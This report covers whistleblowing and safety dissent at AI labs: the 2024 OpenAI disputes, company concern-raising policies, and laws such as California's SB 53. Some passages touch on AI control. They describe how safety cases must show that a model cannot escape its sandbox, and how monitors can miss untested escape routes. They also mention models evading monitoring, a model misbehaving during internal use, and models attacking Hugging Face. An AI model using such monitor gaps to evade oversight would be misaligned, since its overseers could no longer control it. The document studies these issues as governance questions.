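Jan Leike led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both left in mid-May 2024. On 17 May, the day of Vox's first article, Leike explained his reasons on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He thought much more effort should go into security, monitoring, and preparing for the next models. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research, and that "safety culture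 and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Leike was senior enough to take his objections directly to the people who set the budget. They heard him, probably many times, but kept allocating staff and computers as they thought best. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team the same week and moved its remaining members to other groups.

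Nobody is known to have punished Leike for arguing. He lost a dispute about resources, and a rule against retaliation would not have helped him. A rule like the one at Naval Reactors, which sends a written dissent to the decision-maker, would also have added little, because the decision-maker at OpenAI already knew what Leike thought.

### The letter of 4 June 2024

Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. They argued that AI companies know much more than governments about what their models can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share that information. Employees could share it, but confidentiality agreements forbid them to tell anyone but the company. The signers thought the usual whistleblowing laws were little help because they protect people who report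 crimes, and many of the dangers of AI are not yet illegal.

They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to withhold vested equity or other earned benefits from critics;
- to set up a way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, with anonymity that they can verify;
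- to support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first request 12 days earlier. The fourth asked for much more. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed, and should not release confidential material unnecessarily. But they did not propose anyone to judge whether a channel was adequate or had failed, so an employee could decide too soon that it had failed, or a company could always deny it.

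Seven of the 13 signers gave their names. Five had left OpenAI: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The other six signed anonymously. All came from OpenAI, and four still worked there. Altman had apologised 17 days earlier, but no current OpenAI employee signed by name. Nanda kept his job and leads a research team at Google DeepMind, which is some evidence that signing by name need not end a career. Nobody can tell how many of the 13 had raised their concerns internally before signing.

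In *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer is sympathetic but points out that the signers described few actual events. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's New York Times was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Newton allows that confidentiality agreements may have kept the signers from saying more. That is a reasonable excuse, but readers still have to trust 13 people, six of them anonymous, on matters they cannot check.

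OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She also pointed to a new board safety committee and an anonymous hotline that had opened in April. A hotline run by the company meets only part of the second request, since the signers also wanted a route to regulators and outside experts. Google did not respond to reporters.

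### The complaint to the SEC

The next step was a formal complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. The SEC enforces rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from reporting concerns to regulators. OpenAI's contracts could come under those rules even though the SEC does not judge whether AI models are safe.

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers' representatives mentioned the complaint and asked the SEC's chair for an investigation, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post reported on the letter on 13 July. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release from the same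 day, says the contracts blocked staff from taking safety concerns to federal regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the agreements appeared to require employees to ask the company's permission before doing so. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop such reports.

Because the complainants are anonymous, it is not known whether they had objected inside OpenAI beforehand. The SEC has not disclosed whether it took any action.

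Five senators wrote to Altman about the matter in July. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley, who had received a copy of the whistleblowers' letter, sent OpenAI three questions to answer by 15 August (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether it had rewritten its agreements, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many times in that period employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities and what OpenAI had decided in each case. Answers to the last question would have shown whether staff were asking for permission.

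Grassley also raised a second Post report, in which employees said OpenAI's safety team had rushed its tests of a new model, GPT-4o, to meet a launch date in May. The employees spoke to the newspaper after the launch, when their objections could no longer affect it.

### Google, Microsoft and other companies

AIWI has compared six people who publicly raised concerns at AI and technology companies.

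| Person and company | Whom they told first | What happened to them | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google, 2018 | Asked for explanations inside Google for about a month | Resigned | Google ended work on a censored search engine for China |
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Her managers | Lost her job | Google revised how it reviews sensitive research |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla, from 2021 | Tesla | Surveillance and sanctions; won two court cases but remained out of work | Tesla recalled two million vehicles |
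| Frances Haugen, Facebook | AIWI lists only outside bodies | Left and testified to legislators | Influenced British and EU laws on online safety |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2024 | Microsoft, then OpenAI | Kept his job | Microsoft updated some safety features |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | AIWI lists only outside bodies | Resigned, with about $2 million at stake | OpenAI dropped its exit terms |

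AIWI says in its overview that most of these people tried internal channels first, but in its announcement of the same research it says all six did. Kokotajlo's conversation with Altman suggests that the overview understates how many did, at least if an informal talk with the chief executive counts as an internal channel.

AIWI also reports that every case led to some change at the company. This is a poor guide to how often speaking up brings change, because AIWI worked from public information, and people whom their companies quietly ignored are unlikely to appear in it. AIWI began with more than 70 cases and published accounts of those about AI safety or the leading AI companies. It invited the whistleblowers to review their stories but did not contact the companies.

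Timnit Gebru co-led Google's research on the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, including bias, misuse and environmental costs. Her manager, Samy Bengio, approved the paper and she submitted it to a conference. Executives then told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. They gave Bengio a list of the paper's supposed flaws that he could read aloud to her but not send, according to Wired. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply that asked how she might revise the paper.

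When she got no useful answer, Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had criticised the paper and set up a more open review process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave after handing over her work. She also e-mailed an internal group of women and allies, telling them that writing more documents would only tire them out. Google immediately accepted what it called her resignation, and she announced on 2 December 2020 that it had fired her.

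Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told staff that Timnit Gebru had submitted the paper without allowing the two weeks that reviewers needed, and that it ignored relevant research. Her supporters replied in a petition that the paper had passed the normal review five weeks before the executives stepped in, according to AIWI's *Timnit Gebru*. Both accounts could be true if the reviewers had approved a late submission. But a missed deadline does not explain why Gebru could not see the objections in writing. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed the petition by 15 December.

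Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how Gebru's departure had affected people, and an internal investigation led to new rules on sensitive research and employees' exits. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, on the day it announced the rules. It accused Mitchell of copying files out of the company. She said she had been looking for evidence about Gebru's treatment.

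Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found that its image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexual pictures from harmless requests. He wrote in a letter quoted by Fortune (2024) that the words "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman. He repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the product or at least give it an adult age rating. On Microsoft's advice, he took his findings to OpenAI. When that failed, he published a letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn in December 2023, but deleted it after a manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded its removal.

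In March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, and asked Microsoft's board for an independent investigation, according to The Durango Herald. A naval supervisor who hears an objection has to resolve it before the work continues, but Microsoft referred Jones to another company and never withdrew the product.

These cases suggest that OpenAI's response to bad news was fairly typical. Google and Microsoft staff also went to their own managers first and got an unsatisfactory answer or an order to keep quiet. Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. OpenAI stood out because it tied silence to equity that people had already earned, and kept the arrangement secret.

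### What had changed by October 2024

Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements on 1 June 2024. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, announced the change in July, after people had started asking about the terms in public, and said the company would not enforce those in older agreements. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic still had confidentiality obligations, and no law yet stopped another AI company from using terms like those OpenAI had dropped.

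In September, Saunders, who had signed the June letter, testified to the Senate that AI companies were rushing to build advanced systems without knowing how to make them safe. He asked for stronger whistleblower protections.

In October, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its rules for staff who report a problem. Its Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. OpenAI said it had "long had" the policy, so the policy may already have been in force when Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board.

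## What AI labs' written policies ask of staff

In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its first published policy on raising concerns, which was three pages long, with a 13-page one. The new policy is the fullest that any frontier AI company has made public, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It gives engineers whose colleagues have stopped listening somewhere else to take a concern, but OpenAI does not oblige them to do so. The policy also has no rule that a test or launch must wait while somebody considers the concern. Anthropic has published a narrower policy, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have apparently kept theirs private.

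### One concern's route through OpenAI

Suppose an OpenAI engineer learns that the monitoring software was down for half of a test of a new model's hacking ability. The score is already in the documents for a launch three weeks away, and nobody has mentioned the outage. Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), this would count as an "AI safety concern", which means a good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy's examples include gaps in the launch process and weaknesses in monitoring.

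OpenAI wants the engineer to start by talking to colleagues. It thinks ordinary research and launch discussions are usually the best place to settle safety concerns, because judging a concern takes a lot of background knowledge. This is sensible, since the person who ran the test can quickly explain what an outsider might need a week to learn. OpenAI also expects managers to take a concern seriously and pass it on promptly.

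If the launch leader replies that the score would have been the same anyway, the engineer can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. Staff may use either "at any time", so the engineer did not have to wait for a refusal. OpenAI says it has no access to technical data that could identify an anonymous reporter, and Compliance can send further questions through the line without learning who is answering. But if only four people knew that the monitor had failed, the launch leader may be able to guess who reported it.

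Compliance then reviews the concern with experts on the subject to find out whether "the right decision makers" have made, or are making, the decision with "sufficient information". The reviewers do not have to decide whether the model is safe. If the executives in charge of the launch had not heard about the monitor, Compliance can take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. If the executives knew and chose to go ahead, Compliance may conclude that this was a business or policy decision by the appropriate people. Compliance tells the engineer when the review is over, but OpenAI warns that some concerns will not be resolved to the employee's complete satisfaction.

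This procedure suits a concern that got lost on its way up the company. If a summary left out the broken monitor, Compliance can tell the executives about it. The procedure offers much less to an employee whose executives have heard the concern and disagree with it, as in Jan Leike's dispute with OpenAI's leaders in 2024. The two employees who e-mailed top executives about weak monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face were in the same position.

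OpenAI sets no deadline for the review, so the engineer also cannot know whether it will finish before the launch, which is three weeks away.

### Misconduct gets an investigator

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct quite differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaking a law, regulation or company policy, or endangering people at work | A risk that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society |
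| Where to take it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the Integrity Line and others | Preferably ordinary discussion, but Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time |
| What happens | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | Compliance and subject experts review the concern, without a formal investigation |
| What they try to establish | Whether somebody broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
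| First reply | OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within 2 business days | No time stated |
| Later news | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Notice that the review has ended |
| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

OpenAI's reason for the difference is that people can disagree about safety in good faith. An investigator can establish whether somebody copied a secret file, but can't settle through interviews whether a model is too dangerous to release. Some safety concerns are factual, though. For example, an investigator could check the logs to find out whether the monitor was running during a test. AIWI counts the new deadlines among the policy's main improvements, but OpenAI sets them out only for misconduct.

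The two categories overlap. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but it classes an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct. The engineer would therefore get an investigator by alleging that somebody deliberately ran the test without a monitor, but only a review by reporting that the monitor had failed. This gives people a reason to accuse colleagues whose intentions they may know nothing about. An objection to a leader's judgement, which is a harder kind of challenge, also gets the weaker procedure.

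OpenAI's policy lists retaliation as misconduct, so an engineer who is punished for raising a safety concern can report it. OpenAI may check on the engineer 30 to 45 days after the case closes. The policy defines retaliation fairly broadly, including deliberate isolation as well as demotion and dismissal. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who resents a critic could describe a bad review that way.

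### Expecting, asking and encouraging

OpenAI uses stronger wording for reporting misconduct than for raising safety concerns. It "expects" staff to tell the company about conduct that might break its policies, but calls raising a safety concern "appropriate and encouraged" and asks staff to take the concern further if discussion has not resolved it. It opens the policy with firmer wording than in either passage, saying that anyone who sees something that "feels off" and could create a serious risk "should speak up".

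Speaking up is a duty in the Navy. Seacrest, the fire control technician on Greeneville, went before a disciplinary hearing for not reporting an approaching ship. OpenAI names no penalty for an engineer who notices a broken monitor and does not report it.

The difference is even clearer after somebody has objected and been overruled. A sailor should keep objecting, but OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to "pause and reflect" on whether it came from good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." This is fair advice for most disputes in a research company, where people disagree every day and somebody has to decide. But well-meaning executives can reason carefully, listen to everyone and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI also says staff should raise decisions that worry them on grounds of safety or integrity.

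OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against people who refuse to take part in misconduct. It does not promise the same protection to an engineer who refuses to continue a test that seems unsafe but breaks no rule, which would be the equivalent of a reactor operator leaving the control rods where they are.

OpenAI tells staff they may go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without warning the company first, but its policy lists leaks to the media as an example of misconduct. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) says that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. It gives national security as one reason.

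### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its "RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy" in December 2025 (AIWI, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy*, 2025). The two-page document explains how people working for the company can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's rules for developing more dangerous models. It links to an outside company's anonymous reporting platform, which staff can open on a personal device and former staff can also use.

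An Anthropic engineer who finds a broken monitor can report a suspected breach, and point to the rule, only if the RSP required that monitor. Otherwise the published policy is little help, however dangerous the gap may be. What the policy covers also changes whenever Anthropic rewrites the RSP, because the company can't breach a promise it has removed.

Anthropic has said that its internal rules go further. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index and sent them a questionnaire about whistleblowing in 2025. Anthropic answered that its policy, then private, also covered pressure to suppress concerns, misleading statements to regulators or the public, and credible safety concerns even where no specific rule had been broken. The institute's index that November also found three main channels for safety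 concerns in Anthropic's public list of voluntary commitments, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). AIWI's word "partial" seems fair, because outsiders can read the rules for one kind of concern but must rely on Anthropic's description of the rest.

Anthropic employees ordinarily raise concerns informally, as OpenAI's do. An employee would usually post a concern in a chat channel that colleagues can read, or write to the head of the relevant team if the work is restricted. Others can then add what they know. But objecting in front of the whole company takes some confidence, and a new employee may have less of it than a well-known researcher.

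### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose

In January 2026 AIWI wrote that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. None of the three was known to have published one by early December. Google DeepMind might dispute this, because it told the Future of Life Institute that its policy was public and pointed to Google's code of conduct. It also mentioned several internal policies that cover whistleblowing, which outsiders cannot read.

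Four of the large American labs answered the institute's questions in 2025, before OpenAI revised its policy. Meta was not among them.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Not at the time | Cited Google's code of conduct | No |
| Does it cover safety concerns that break no specific rule? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it cover misleading statements about AI to outsiders? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
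| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without specified technical protection |
| Does it protect disclosure outside the company? | Yes, broadly | Yes, broadly | Yes, broadly | Only to a competent regulator |

Judging by these answers, xAI has by far the weakest policy, since it covers only violations of laws and regulations. An xAI engineer who thought a lawful model was dangerous would have no formal right to raise the concern. Google DeepMind described the most detailed timetable, with an acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, staff may escalate the concern inside or outside the company.

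The companies were describing themselves, however, and OpenAI's answers can be compared with what it published a few months later. One question asked about disclosure to outside parties, such as accredited journalists, and OpenAI claimed to protect it under all the conditions that the institute listed. But its attached note mentioned only government agencies, and its 2026 policy treats media leaks as misconduct. All four companies also said that their whistleblowing staff could start an investigation without management's approval, even into senior managers, but at OpenAI a safety concern does not lead to a formal investigation. Google DeepMind's and xAI's answers may be more accurate, but nobody outside can check them.

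### Whether staff trust the channels

AIWI and a group of whistleblowing specialists reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and gave the company 13 recommendations. In a preliminary assessment, AIWI found that the new version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may have had little effect on the changes. The main improvements were a separate category for AI safety and a central role for Compliance. Under the old policy, the Legal team, which has to protect the company, had been heavily involved.

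AIWI still found serious gaps. OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated right of appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee. Only the appendix for the European Union promises to get a person's consent before revealing their identity. The policy also does not make clear whether an employee could enforce the ban on retaliation in court, beyond what the law already requires. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. In December 2025 Transformer had also found the earlier policy quite general, with few specific guarantees.

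AIWI advises people at any AI lab to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues, which found that people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people report internally first, so they would make up most of the cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than going outside. On a submarine, by contrast, a reactor operator is expected to take a concern to the officer of the watch without consulting a lawyer first.

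There is little evidence about what lab staff think. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges labs to publish their policies, draws on interviews with current and former insiders and an anonymous survey. AIWI reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's system. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", and a former insider said that managers automatically learned who had attended training on whistleblowing. AIWI gives no sample size or percentages, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer. Still, the remarks resemble the airline first officers' worries about their relationship with the captain.

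Companies could provide more useful evidence than a handful of quotations by publishing how many reports they receive, how they resolve them, and how many of the people who made them have since left. AIWI found no AI company that does so. The practice is common elsewhere, and a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to pay fewer and smaller government fines. A well-run company may both hear more from its staff and break fewer rules, so the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines, but it does suggest that a lab would have no reason to be ashamed of a high number.

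### Dissent reports and vetoes over training

The Raising Concerns Policy depends on an employee deciding to speak, but OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 require somebody to look for faults before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues. The process begins with the training team's safety case. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard.

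According to Bu (卜) in the Wallstreetcn report, the safety case has three technical parts. The team must explain how it will prevent the model from learning bad behaviour in training, for example by fixing tasks that let the model score well by cheating. It must show that the model cannot escape the closed environment where it runs. It must also have monitors that catch the known kinds of misbehaviour.

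Someone else then writes the dissent report. Bu's Chinese phrase for this person can mean another member of the same team or someone from a different team. A teammate knows the weak points but shares the team's deadline and probably its boss. An outsider can be blunt with less risk but may need weeks to understand the run.

Suppose the safety case includes the claim that the monitors would catch a model trying to reach the internet. The dissenter reads the test results and finds that the monitors caught every method the team had thought of, but that nobody had tried any others. The guidelines require the training team to respond, which it might do by running more tests or by arguing that the remaining methods are far-fetched. The response doesn't have to satisfy the dissenter, so the dispute may still be open when the papers reach senior leaders.

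Unlike a minority opinion at Naval Reactors, the dissent report is an assigned job, so leaders should never receive a safety case that nobody has criticised. But an engineer who is worried about the run may not be the person assigned. That engineer would have to persuade the dissenter to include the worry or use the Raising Concerns Policy.

The head of research (or a vice president), the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the training run. The head of safety therefore has far more power over training than the Safety Advisory Group has over releases, because the group can only make recommendations.

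Nobody below that level has a veto, including the dissenter, the engineers who run the monitors, the rest of the safety staff and the members of the training team. Bu reports that the board's Safety and Security Committee must be able to see the safety case and that auditors must have enough access to verify it, but does not list either as having a veto. An engineer who wants to stop a run must therefore convince at least one of the three leaders. By contrast, the test engineer in a naval shipyard can stop a reactor test over a condition that is only "potentially unsafe".

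A veto is useful only if its holder is willing to use it. The head of research has to deliver better models, and people will see a stopped run as a failure without seeing the accident it prevented. OpenAI tries to correct this by holding the leaders in charge of a run accountable, in their performance reviews, for its safety case and for the response to any incident. The veto may also lead executives who fear delays to appoint a head of safety who is unlikely to cause them. A compliant head of safety with the power to stop a run may find fewer problems than a determined expert who can only argue.

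Staff without a veto can still set off a pause in two ways. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole in the closed environment, OpenAI must immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run. An engineer who reports such a hole therefore has a good chance of stopping the work. Training also pauses when a serious alert goes unacknowledged, but a manager could acknowledge the alert, leave the investigation until morning and let the run continue.

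The guidelines would also let more people see the evidence after a serious incident. OpenAI must keep tamper-proof records of what its models do. During an investigation, employees can ask for the original records and samples of the misbehaving model's output, and investigators must send staff regular updates. An engineer who doubts an executive's summary could then compare it with the original records. OpenAI also commits to publishing the findings afterwards.

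OpenAI expected to change these early guidelines. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a central system could stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That is fast enough for almost any emergency, but it depends on someone with the authority giving the order.

### Concerns that changed a decision

The best-documented case of a lab changing course over a problem it found internally comes from OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a small number of OpenAI staff were using a new model built for long tasks when it failed in ways that earlier tests had not picked up. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and trained the model further. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, since a series of harmless-looking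 steps can add up to harm, and gave users more control over the model before restoring limited access.

Releasing a model to staff first is supposed to work this way. People noticed unexpected behaviour, and the company stopped to find out more before continuing, much as a questioning attitude requires. But OpenAI attributes the observation to "we" in its summary, which could mean a junior engineer who insisted on a pause or a vice president who saw the failure personally. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will act on a failure it has seen, but it does little to show that an employee can change an executive's mind.

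Korbak, Wang and Balesni criticise OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, but they also write that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the company dismissed the three of them in October 2026. Wang had helped to lead the safety cases programme. The three had little reason to flatter OpenAI after their dismissal, so their description of the earlier culture deserves some weight, although they do not link it to a particular decision.

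Many more successes may have gone unreported. If an engineer points out a broken monitor and the launch leader reruns the test, neither has any reason to tell a newspaper, and the labs don't publish how often this happens.

Timing may explain some of the difference between the known cases. OpenAI paused the long-task model after staff had watched it misbehave. The two employees who e-mailed executives about monitoring could only predict trouble, and The Straits Times reports that independent researchers' findings of security flaws at OpenAI were also dismissed at first. On 9 September 2026, after its models had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing and had set "clearer rules for when to escalate concerns".

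## What the law now protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developers of the largest AI models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation, and contractors have almost no protection. Staff can enforce the law in court, unlike a company policy.

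### Who counts as a covered employee

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold by late January 2026, and only OpenAI counted as large. The law would not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

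The strongest protection belongs to a "covered employee". The Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and this causes death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
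- the developer loses control of a model and somebody is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Nobody yet knows how many people this definition covers. LawAI points out that anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could cover a large share of a lab's staff. A narrow reading might cover only part of the safety team. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, which would include people like the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026. A court may have to decide. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the uncertainty dates from late in the bill's passage,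 when amendments narrowed who was eligible.

### What the employee must believe

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee is still protected if that belief turns out to be wrong.

The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property, not counting a fall in a company's share value. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

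LawAI criticises the results of this definition. An employee who expects 49 deaths cannot rely on it, nor can one who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. It also excludes any cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large. The attack on Hugging Face was the kind of event the definition covers, but an OpenAI employee who had foreseen it would also have needed reason to expect more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, which few engineers could estimate in advance.

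A violation is easier to recognise. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it is following its framework. An employee who knows that the company did not carry out a test as it promised in the framework can cite the framework. However, the company writes the framework itself and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

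### Whom the employee can tell

A covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee does not have to report to a manager first. The Attorney General also runs a telephone hotline.

SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, even when the danger is imminent. LawAI doubts whether the law's term "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The law forbids developers from using contracts to block protected reports. The exit agreements that OpenAI dropped in 2024 could not now stop a covered employee from going to the Attorney General, but SB 53 does not prevent a company from paying departing staff to refrain from criticising it in public.

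Large developers must give covered employees an internal process for reporting anonymously. Under FindLaw's published version of the Labor Code, the company must update the employee who reported every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. For safety concerns, OpenAI's published policy promises only notice when a review ends.

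An employee needs only good faith to use the process, but needs reasonable cause, a stricter test, to be protected against retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under this section if the company identified and punished them. SB 53 also does not forbid the company from trying to identify whoever made a report. LawAI expects companies will often succeed, particularly if only a few people may use the channel.

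### What happens after retaliation

Suppose a researcher reports a danger, and two months later the lab fires them, citing poor performance. The researcher can sue, but must show that the report was probably a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The lab must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the researcher anyway for legitimate reasons.

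Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 dispute with OpenAI shows why that second step matters. If SB 53 had been in force and had covered his security memo to the board, he would first have had to prove that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have needed strong evidence that it would have fired him for sharing a document with outside researchers even if he had not sent the memo.

A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial if there is reasonable cause to think that the company broke the law. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other staff, who may stay silent after seeing what happened to a colleague. An appeal does not suspend the order. Temporary relief could help a researcher who cannot wait years for a verdict. Successful plaintiffs can also recover their lawyers' fees.

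California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million when a large developer violates SB 53's other requirements. LawAI thinks a company with revenue above $500 million will ignore the smaller fine, and that the risk of a lawsuit is a better deterrent.

### Three people with the same evidence

Suppose three people at a large California lab learn that a monitor failed during half of a test of a new model's hacking ability, although the lab's framework promised that the whole test would be monitored. All three reasonably believe the model could attack a power grid without human direction and cause more than $1 billion in damage.

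| | Safety researcher | Product engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the lab broke its framework | Protected | Protected | Probably unprotected |
| Reports the danger, where the lab has broken no rule | Protected | Probably unprotected | Unprotected |
| Has a right to the anonymous channel | Yes | Not clearly | No |

The safety researcher ran the test, so assessing this risk is part of the job. The researcher can report both the broken promise and the danger to the Attorney General.

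The engineer is fitting the model into a coding product and has no responsibility for catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, including a breach of SB 53, to a government agency or a manager. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. If the framework had never promised a monitor, however, the engineer would have no violation to report, only a danger. The engineer could argue that keeping the product secure is a safety responsibility, and might win, but would have to speak up before knowing whether that argument would succeed.

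The contractor spent three months attacking the model to find its weaknesses and may understand the danger best of the three. Neither SB 53 nor the general law covers contractors. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for a single lab on a long contract could ask a court to treat them as an employee, but that offers little reassurance to someone on a three-month contract.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

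New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds no whistleblower protection. Staff there can use the state's general labour law, which is broader than California's because it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety even if no law is broken. LawAI notes that the danger can be to a single person.

Illinois's general Whistleblower Act protects employees who report suspected violations of state law, including violations of the AI law SB 315. Since 2025 the Whistleblower Act has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

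Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. That protection began on 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 leaves out family members, because in the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI.

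An employer with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently, and tell the person who made it what it has done or plans to do within three months. An employee may also go straight to the authorities. The directive protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. If the employer then punishes someone who reported or went public, it must prove it had another reason.

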